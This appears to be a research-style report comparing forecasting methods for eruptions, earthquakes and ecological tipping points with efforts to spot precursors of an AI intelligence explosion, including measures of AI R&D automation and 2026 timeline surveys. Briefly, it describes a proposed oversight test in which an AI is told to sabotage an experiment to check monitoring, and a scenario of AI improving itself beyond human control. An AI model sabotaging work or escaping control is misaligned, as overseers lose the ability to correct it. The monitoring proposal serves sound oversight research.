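Small errors can change this date a lot. If earthquakes occur at random and the true rate is 20 a day, an observer will often count 16 or 24. A count of 16 would put the eruption 17 days away instead of 10, and a count of 24 would put it 7 days away. The value of α matters even more. With α at 1.5, the same increase from 10 to 20 a day puts the eruption 24 days away.

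### Accuracy before the event and in hindsight

Volcanologists have mostly tested the method on eruptions that had already happened. For example, *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time* (Voight and Cornelius, 1991) showed how the method could have predicted two episodes of lava-dome growth at Mount St Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt in Alaska. Such tests are too easy, because someone who knows the date of an eruption can choose the stretch of data and the value of α that produce the right forecast.

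Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, found that the standard method performed poorly even in retrospective tests. They generated 200 artificial records of strain in which failure came on day 1,000, and applied the method repeatedly as data accumulated. In the last third of the period, it gave too early a date in every record. The bias arose because volcanologists fitted an ordinary straight line to the inverse of the rate. Such a fit assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but taking the inverse of a noisy rate distorts them. Fitting the original rates instead removed most of the bias. But when Bell and colleagues tried both fits on the earthquakes before Mount Etna's eruption of September 1989, both gave dates that were too early, and the standard one routinely gave dates that had already passed.

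Bell, Naylor and Main (2013), in *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes*, calculated how accurate the forecasts could be under ideal conditions. They simulated earthquakes that followed the accelerating curve exactly, so the only source of error was chance in the timing of individual earthquakes. They made forecasts 25 days before the eruption in 500-day sequences. One forecast in ten was wrong by more than 8 days when the forecaster knew the curve's exponent, and by more than 18 days when the forecaster had to estimate it. Real eruptions were harder to forecast because the earthquakes departed from the curve, especially near the end. Even with better instruments, some large errors and false alarms would remain because they follow from the mathematics of the forecasts.

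The method can do much better when the signal is unusually clear. An explosion at Tungurahua in Ecuador on 14 July 2013 followed 24 hours in which 960 earthquakes occurred at an accelerating rate. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2018), in *Volcanic eruption forecasts from accelerating rates of drumbeat long-period earthquakes*, replayed the record and forecast the explosion one hour later than it happened, which was within their margin of error. The earthquakes came at nearly regular intervals, like drumbeats, so their rate was easier to measure than that of random ones. But in the last 200 minutes, when the count mattered most, they came so fast that they merged into a continuous tremor and could not all be counted.

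This is one exceptionally good sequence, analysed afterwards, so it can't show how often the method would succeed. The fit also didn't confirm the theory behind the equation, which usually represents rock fracturing throughout a volcano, because these earthquakes came from a single source that moved repeatedly.

A fairer test counts every alarm over a long period, including the false ones. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, ran this test on one volcano, using the average number of earthquakes over five days to trigger five-day alarms. The alarms caught 65% of eruptions and were on less than 20% of the time. Random alarms covering the same share of time would have caught at most about 20%, so the signal was useful. But there were many false alarms. If a volcano like this erupted twice a year, alarms covering 20% of the time would mean about 15 a year, of which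 about 13 would be false. Grasso and Zaliapin also found the best settings by comparing results on the same record, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new eruptions.

Sometimes an apparent precursor is an error in the data or analysis. The volcanologist Andrew Bell explained in *Earthquakes are not enough warning for some volcanic eruptions* (2013) that instruments have become more sensitive and so record more small earthquakes. Earlier studies did not allow for this and counted some data twice, so they reported that earthquakes increased before eruptions even when they had not.

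### Raised probabilities without earthquake predictions

Earthquake prediction has a much worse record. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila in central Italy in April 2009, the Italian government convened an international commission to review what scientists could have known beforehand. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), found that the search for a diagnostic precursor had not produced a successful short-term prediction scheme. A diagnostic precursor is a signal that indicates the place, time and size of a coming earthquake with high probability. The commission considered radon gas, groundwater levels, electrical changes and strange animal behaviour, among other candidates.

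The commission distinguished a prediction, which states whether an earthquake will happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009, three months before the large one. But such swarms are common in that part of Italy, and most end without a disaster. Seismologists can identify a small earthquake as a foreshock only after the large one.

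A swarm can still raise the probability of a large earthquake. Jordan and colleagues give the example of a rise from 0.01% to 1%. This hundredfold increase could justify checking emergency supplies, but if officials evacuated a city at every such warning, they would be wrong 99 times out of 100. If they waited until the probability reached 50%, nearly every large earthquake would come without an evacuation.

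A local technician who measured radon announced several predictions before the L'Aquila earthquake, and at least two were false alarms. The commission found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

Seismologists also placed instruments where they expected an earthquake and waited for it. The Parkfield section of California's San Andreas fault had produced six similar earthquakes between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey was 95% confident that the next would come before January 1993. It came in 2004, so even a record of six earthquakes at one site was not enough to predict when the next would occur. The earthquakes expected in experiments in Japan and Turkey also did not occur within the predicted periods.

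Aftershocks are more predictable. A large earthquake is followed by thousands of them, and their frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. Italian seismologists issued daily aftershock forecasts from the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake, and later tests found that the forecasts tracked the real aftershocks with significant skill.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

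Ecologists and climate scientists look for warning signs that many different systems share. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that a wide class of systems may show similar signs as they approach a tipping point, where they shift suddenly to a different state. The best-known sign is critical slowing down. For example, a healthy lake recovers quickly from a storm or a hot week, but as it nears a tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken and each recovery takes longer.

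In a simple model, let x be the lake's distance from its normal state, measured once a week:

next week's x = a × this week's x + a random shock.

The number a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after a week. It is also the correlation between one week's x and the next week's, which researchers can estimate from ordinary records without disturbing the lake. The variance of x is s²/(1 − a²), where s² is the variance of the shocks. This is 1.3 times s² when a is 0.5, 5.3 times when a is 0.9, and 50 times when a is 0.99. A lake close to tipping should therefore drift further from its normal state and stay away longer, even if the weather is no worse.

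*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an undisturbed neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is good evidence because the researchers caused the shift themselves and had a second lake to compare it with. However, they tested only one food web this way, and the warning signs may have appeared after the change had begun.

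Lenton (2011) describes a range of early warnings, from knowing that an event could happen, through judging that it is becoming more likely, to forecasting when it will happen. Critical slowing down mainly supports the judgement that an event is becoming more likely, and doesn't give its date. A lake whose a is 0.9 could tip next year if pollution keeps rising, or never if the rise stops.

Some shifts give no such warning. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed this in 2010 with ecological models, and Hastings said in Science 2.0's *Global Warming Tipping Points May Arrive Without Warning* that systems can "tip" precipitously. Critical slowing down requires a restoring force that weakens gradually. If one enormous storm pushes a healthy lake past its threshold, the value of *a* can still be 0.5 the week before, so a steady reading does not rule out a sudden shift.

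### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often test these signals on historical collapses because they can't easily run experiments on a climate or an ocean. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), for example, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues looked for slowing down before abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that choosing records because they end in collapse creates a bias. They simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, with no approaching tipping point, and found that the usual statistics gave false warnings unusually often for these systems.

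This happens because a stable lake can cross its threshold by chance, after a run of bad weeks that each take it further from normal. During such a run, each week resembles the one before and the swings get larger, as they do in critical slowing down. Most lakes that have bad runs recover, but studies of collapses leave those lakes out.

Studying only the cases that ended in collapse can make a warning signal look much more reliable than it is. Suppose that 10 lakes in 1,000 collapse, and that a signal appears before 8 of the 10 collapses. Someone who studied only those 10 lakes would call the signal 80% accurate. But if the signal also appears in 40% of the 990 healthy lakes, or 396 of them, a lake with the signal has only about a 2% chance of collapsing.

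Earthquake research has the same gap, according to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009). Researchers tend to publish cases in which a signal came before an earthquake, so nobody knows how many earthquakes came without one. They also often fail to record how the signal behaves in quiet periods, so its false alarm rate is unknown too.

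One partial remedy is to replay old records and give the method only the data available at each moment. Biondini, D'Orazio and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy based on temporal variation*, used this test on alarms based on the changing proportion of small to large earthquakes. It prevents a method from using future data directly, but the people who design the method may already know what happened.

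### Slowing down and runaway growth

Critical slowing down is a poor fit for an intelligence explosion because it describes systems that return to normal after a disturbance. Runaway growth does not return to its earlier path, so an observer would have no recovery time to measure. In the feedback equation for AI software, each doubling of software quality multiplies a small percentage lead or setback by 2^ε. At Chan and colleagues' central value of 0.39 for ε, a 10% lead grows to about 13% after one doubling.

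A similar signal could appear beforehand if AI already did all the research but r was still below 1 and rising. ε would then be negative, and a lead would halve after 1/|ε| doublings. This takes about 3.6 doublings when r is 0.727, the low end of the interval that Chan and colleagues cite, and ten when ε has risen to −0.1. At r = 1 the lead never shrinks. To use this signal, an observer would have to know how far software would have progressed without the disturbance and then wait for several more doublings, by which time r could have changed again.

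The failure forecast method is a closer match to AI than the lake studies because Voight's equation describes growth that feeds on itself, so the method's errors in ideal conditions are more relevant. An AI forecaster would also face the harder version of the volcano problem, in which the exponent is unknown. In the simulated eruptions, having to estimate the exponent more than doubled the error.

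### What makes a precursor usable

The fields where forecasting succeeded had repeated events to learn from, an at least roughly understood mechanism, and dense measurement. A field can sometimes manage with less of one if it has more of another. Short-term eruption forecasts still rely on recognising patterns, and the National Academies' *Forecasting Eruptions* (2017) notes that no single physical model explains the full range of volcanic activity. Volcanologists can work this way because volcanoes erupt repeatedly. Scheffer and colleagues, quoted in Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009), likewise thought researchers might find the thresholds for transitions they could observe repeatedly, such as those in lakes.

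A large amount of data is not enough for a forecast if it leaves out the quantity that controls the event. Seismologists have catalogued huge numbers of small earthquakes, but they know little about the stresses on faults, which determine when a large earthquake starts. Two sensitive strainmeters about 20 km from the L'Aquila earthquake recorded nothing unusual beforehand.

Experiments could test the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, and access to company data could make measurements denser, but forecasters would still have no past explosions to learn from.

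Observers could still learn something from years without an explosion. If a proposed precursor appeared in three of ten such years, they would know that it gives false alarms fairly often. But they could not estimate how often it misses explosions until some had occurred.

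## Precursors of an intelligence explosion in AI research

No intelligence explosion has happened yet to learn from, so people have tried to work out in advance which developments should count as warnings. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that they would never agree on any such warning.

### Yudkowsky's case against a fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. It opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

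Yudkowsky argues that when there may be a fire, people don't want to look panicky, so each of them watches the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire.

He gave several reasons to expect no such signal for AGI:

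1. Inventions often look distant until just before they arrive, even to the inventors. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he produced one.
2. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else knows less. A physicist outside Fermi's project could have thought nuclear energy decades away while the first reactor was already running.
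3. Researchers judge the distance by how hard their own work feels, but their tools keep improving. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier. Work at the frontier will still feel hard, because companies don't pay experts to do easy things.
4. Most experts who call AGI distant have no model of progress behind the claim. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. The best score was then 50–60%, and within months researchers had reported about 70%.
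5. People can always argue about what an achievement means. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a computer could play chess well without much general ability. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used more general methods, so Yudkowsky took its success more seriously, but others could still reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

He added that waiting for an alarm would be a mistake even if AGI were far off. By his analogy, people who learned that aliens would land in thirty years would start thinking about it that day.

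Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years away, so the examples for the first reason show that an expert's sense of how far away a technology is carries little information. They do not show that AGI is close.

A commenter on the essay compared the position to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. The wait for the next doubling in Li and colleagues' random model has the same property, but the doublings in that model also speed up, which an observer can eventually notice. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore more convincing for a single missing insight than for a process that accelerates in many steps.

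### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people respond too slowly to danger, but doubted that they need an alarm to overcome it. Fire alarms often fail to help people do so. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was ringing. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

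In her view, concern normally builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each step makes the next less embarrassing. She cites the ozone layer as an example. A few scientists worried about it first, and after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, several countries banned the chemicals responsible. She also cites recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A small group of biologists raised the alarm, and others opposed them right up to the Asilomar conference, where scientists debated the risks.

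These cases are good evidence that people can act on ambiguous signs. But the ozone layer thinned over decades, which left time to persuade doubters. In the illustration by Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI research becomes eleven times as fast within seventeen months of full automation. The process Grace describes could work well for AI in general and still be too slow to respond to such a rapid acceleration.

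She also pointed out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides long beforehand how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. Neither writing such a rule in advance nor following it later makes anyone look frightened. So even if no development in AI will be a natural alarm, a company or government could choose a suitable development in advance and commit itself to treating it as an alarm.

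### Canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way of choosing. They named it after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Surveys that ask experts for dates, they objected, show how much the experts disagree but not why, or what evidence would change their minds. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
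2. They draw a map of which milestones depend on which others.
3. They pick out the milestones that many others depend on. These are the canaries.

For example, methods for training neural networks with many layers arguably made possible the later fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Someone with a good map of AI research would have watched those methods instead of following the three fields separately.

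In a hypothetical map of AI research, an AI system has to notice its own mistakes to run experiments without supervision, interpret results, or check other systems' work. Faster coding helps only with running experiments. In this example, noticing mistakes would therefore be the early warning sign, even though faster coding would probably get more attention.

A map of the milestones that must precede an intelligence explosion mainly guards against being surprised by one. If an explosion requires AI that notices its own mistakes, it can't happen before such AI exists. But an explosion may not follow once that milestone is reached, because the map shows only necessary conditions. The map could also be wrong. Experts who believed that beating the world chess champion required general reasoning would have marked it as a late milestone, and Deep Blue's win in 1997 would have given them a false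 alarm.

### What makes a precursor useful

A precursor's usefulness depends on how often it appears without an intelligence explosion following, how often an explosion happens without it, how early it appears, and who can see it.

Two quantities determine how far a possible warning sign should change a forecast. The first, *a*, is the share of intelligence explosions that the sign would precede. The second, *b*, is the share of comparable periods without an explosion in which the sign would appear. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of an explosion by *a*/*b*. Not seeing it multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

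Suppose a forecaster gives an explosion a 10% chance of starting within two years, and that *a* is 90% and *b* is 30%. If the sign appears, the odds triple and the probability rises to 25%. If it doesn't appear, the odds fall by a factor of seven and the probability drops to about 1.6%. The absence of a necessary but common sign is therefore stronger evidence than its presence.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any sign of an intelligence explosion, and a calculation that ignores *b* can give almost any answer. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) took seven achievements, including those of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, and gave each a subjective probability as evidence for nine abilities, such as learning and creativity. They combined these probabilities with Bayes' rule and concluded that general AI had an 83% chance of being achieved.

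For problem solving, the paper raises the probability from 50% to 85% because of Deep Blue alone. This is right only if a computer was 5.7 times as likely to beat Kasparov in a world on its way to general AI as in a world that was not, and the paper gives no evidence that it was. The paper itself cites the rule that confirming something that was expected anyway adds almost no support.

The 83% is also just the average of the nine results. If general AI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the results should be multiplied, which gives about 14%.

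The automation of AI research meets some of these criteria better than chess does, because it is part of the mechanism. It is by definition necessary for an intelligence explosion, but not sufficient, because even full automation would bring only a temporary burst of progress if the returns ratio r is below 1. Full automation would also give little warning, since any explosion would begin at roughly the same time. Partial automation would come earlier but be weaker evidence that an explosion was coming. People working at AI companies are best placed to observe either stage.

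### Fourteen ways to measure automation

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen measures that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. Some are experiments, such as comparing AI systems, people, and teams of both on the same research tasks. Others come from staff surveys, monitoring of daily work, or company accounts. Several are about oversight rather than speed. For example, a company could tell an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether the company's monitoring catches the attempt.

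The table shows five of the measures that bear most directly on how much of the research AI is doing.

| Measure | Effect of more automation | Other possible causes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs, dearer chips | The company |
| Computing power for the company's own AI agents, compared with its customers' use | Rises | Changes in customer demand, more efficient models | The company, though outsiders can make rough estimates |
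| How researchers spend their day | Less coding, more instructing and checking AI | New company priorities | The company |
| Number of researchers | Eventually falls | Funding, the job market | Partly public |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as which training runs to start | Grows | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations | The company, which would regard it as highly sensitive |

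A change in any one measure could have other causes, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. The number of researchers may even rise at first instead of falling, because people become more valuable while AI still can't do some tasks without them, and a company may hire more.

Many measures of automation in AI research lag, showing it only after it has happened. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of regulation. Tests of how well AI does research tasks could give earlier warning, but test scores are hard to translate into predictions about real research.

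The most serious limit is that one remaining human task can hold up everything else. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace, research can speed up by at most

1/(1 − s).

The maximum speedup is twofold when the automated share of research, s, is 50%, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The 9-point rise from 90% to 99% would therefore have a larger effect on the pace than the 40-point rise from 50% to 90%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck, perhaps the choice of research direction, might barely show up in the measures.

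### What the companies reported in 2026

AI scores on public tests of research skill have risen quickly. In CORE-Bench, for example, an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But the company adds that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the laboratories.

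Its most quoted figure is about code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, meaning code that it accepted into its shared software. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. (The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher number.)

This is a large change in how programmers work, but the amount of code written doesn't measure progress. If writing code took 30% of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast. The code also has to be checked. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the bottleneck.

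Compilers, the programs that translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have produced nearly all such instructions for decades. Someone who measured automation from 1955 onwards by the share of machine instructions no longer written by hand would have seen that share climb towards 100% without an intelligence explosion.

A more relevant measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. According to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result could be off if Claude misjudges its own contribution. The measure also treats a routine test as comparable to a decision about the next model's design, although the two are not equally important.

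Two readings six months apart are weak evidence of where the share is heading. A straight line through 1% and 26% would reach 51% by February 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points would already be above 90% in February 2027. Neither projection is a forecast, and the share could also stop at 40% if the remaining work is harder.

OpenAI announced in September, in its post *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. This ratio measures the amount of work agents do, so a company could raise it by running more agents on less important tasks. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half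 of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Who sets them matters more for judging what comes next than how much of the work AI does. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched three futures: the trend stalls, AI makes small teams enormously productive while people keep choosing the direction, or AI systems improve themselves without that human control. Anthropic places itself on the second path. AI could produce a very high share of code or research on both the second and third paths, so that share can't be used to distinguish them. Observers could distinguish them by AI's part in major decisions, but this is one of the measures that companies would be most reluctant to publish.

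*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what each company reports, including staff productivity, how fast experiments run and how often people have to intervene. It finds that neither company has proposed a level at which these measures would trigger limits. Anthropic has its twofold criterion, but that applies to the pace of progress, not to how much of the work AI does.

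### An outside test

Independent evidence is much scarcer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

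This test is closer to real research than most benchmarks because the questions were open-ended, the answers weren't yet public, and the judges knew the subject extremely well. But two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that produced acceptable work half the time would have a one in four chance of failing both times. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

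The result is compatible with what the companies report. OpenAI's claim covers well-defined tasks under human direction, and Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's work without being able to take an open question to a publishable answer. If both accounts are right, AI has automated much of the engineering but relatively little of the judgement about what a result is worth. Repeating the test on thirty papers every six months would provide a good precursor to watch. Outsiders could run it, so the results would not depend on a company's view of itself, and people could compare the scores over time.

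### Warning signs that have already appeared

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a question-and-answer page, lists several signs of imminent AGI that people once proposed: playing chess and Go, passing the Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation), making art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of these, but people never widely agreed that any of them meant AGI was imminent.

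Chess was plainly a false alarm for AGI, because nearly thirty years have passed since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Go is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Yudkowsky asked in his essay whether AlphaGo was a sign of AGI within ten years, and ten years have now passed since it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

He also guessed that shortly before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots have since made the claim about conversation hard to maintain. The debate about papers has shifted from whether AI can write them to whether they are any good, which Kirgis and colleagues tested.

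Yudkowsky gave a good reason why early signs tend to disappoint. Suppose experts name ten tasks that they think require general intelligence, and they are wrong about three. AI will probably do those three first, because they have shortcuts. The first signs to appear are therefore more likely than the others to be false alarms, so lowering one's opinion of them afterwards can be quite reasonable, even if it looks like moving the goalposts. This reasoning does not justify dismissing AI's success at the tenth task.

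Concern about advanced AI has grown without any single alarm, much as Grace expected. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now wants a verifiable international system for slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. But Yudkowsky was right to expect disagreement. When Altman said in July that the singularity had begun, others could conclude from the same evidence that it had not.

Companies can also change the thresholds they set for themselves. When Chan, Padarath and colleagues described Anthropic's policy in March 2026, its threshold for automated research was making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, in one year. By July, the policy instead used the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. The fastest pace can't be lower than the average over the same years, so the change probably raised the threshold. A few months later, METR found that Anthropic's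 progress had roughly doubled.

The new wording is defensible, because with a slow baseline the 2024 speed-up could have counted as automation. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or to delay reaching it. It would help if the company also published its latest measurement under the old definition.

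## Forecasts of a date compared with forecasts from precursors

Most published forecasts of advanced AI give a date instead of a list of signs to watch for. In 2026 the dates ranged from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters were predicting different events. None of these events is an intelligence explosion, though some would probably come shortly before one.

### Current dates and the events they refer to

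The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

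The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Given arrival, the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians for two questions may come from different experts.)

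In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and it released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nearly 20,000 invitations produced 1,580 usable answers. The respondents probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

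In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The criteria include passing a two-hour Turing test and being able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The project's model forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" stage, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes Kokotajlo's move from late 2029 partly to METR's time horizons growing faster than he had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated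 coder would need from three years to one.

By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, after METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

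| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as most of the panel will judge it | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
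| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

### Differences of wording and differences of opinion

The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, although they come from the same pool of researchers. They should be nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large.

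The survey contains another contradiction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. That is twelve years after the survey's forecast date for machines doing every task better than people, presumably including mathematics.

Looser definitions produce much earlier dates. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years.

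Some forecasts give a date without defining the event. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with the words "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich grades his predictions every year (the last ten had two hits, five partial hits and three misses) but hasn't explained what would count as a hit for this one.

Wording explains only some of the differences, though. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That threshold is at least as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, apart from the panel's requirements on price and availability. The median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues had six months' more evidence and assumed no deliberate slowdown, but most of this gap is probably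 a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

Forecasters can disagree even when they use the same definition and the same model. The three August medians for the automated coder are only 26 months apart, but the dates by which each forecaster was 90% sure it would have arrived are April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions at that time, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts all agreed, their shared forecast would still be quite uncertain.

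Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups disagreed about what AI will be able to do but largely agreed about how those abilities would affect unemployment.

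Careful wording can also make a question ambiguous. To get forecasts it can score, the Forecasting Research Institute often asks what its panel will say in the future. One question asked what percentage of panel members would pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), objected that an answer of 30% for "rapid" could mean either a 30% chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid or certainty that 30% of its members will.

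### How past forecasts have done

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy, and found no support for the popular claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive just within their own lifetimes.

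In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. These forecasts are therefore unlike a date that always stays twenty years away, which would tell people nothing. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts that the Metaculus median for general AI also moved earlier, from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters reacted too little to new evidence each time, although a few revisions can't prove it.

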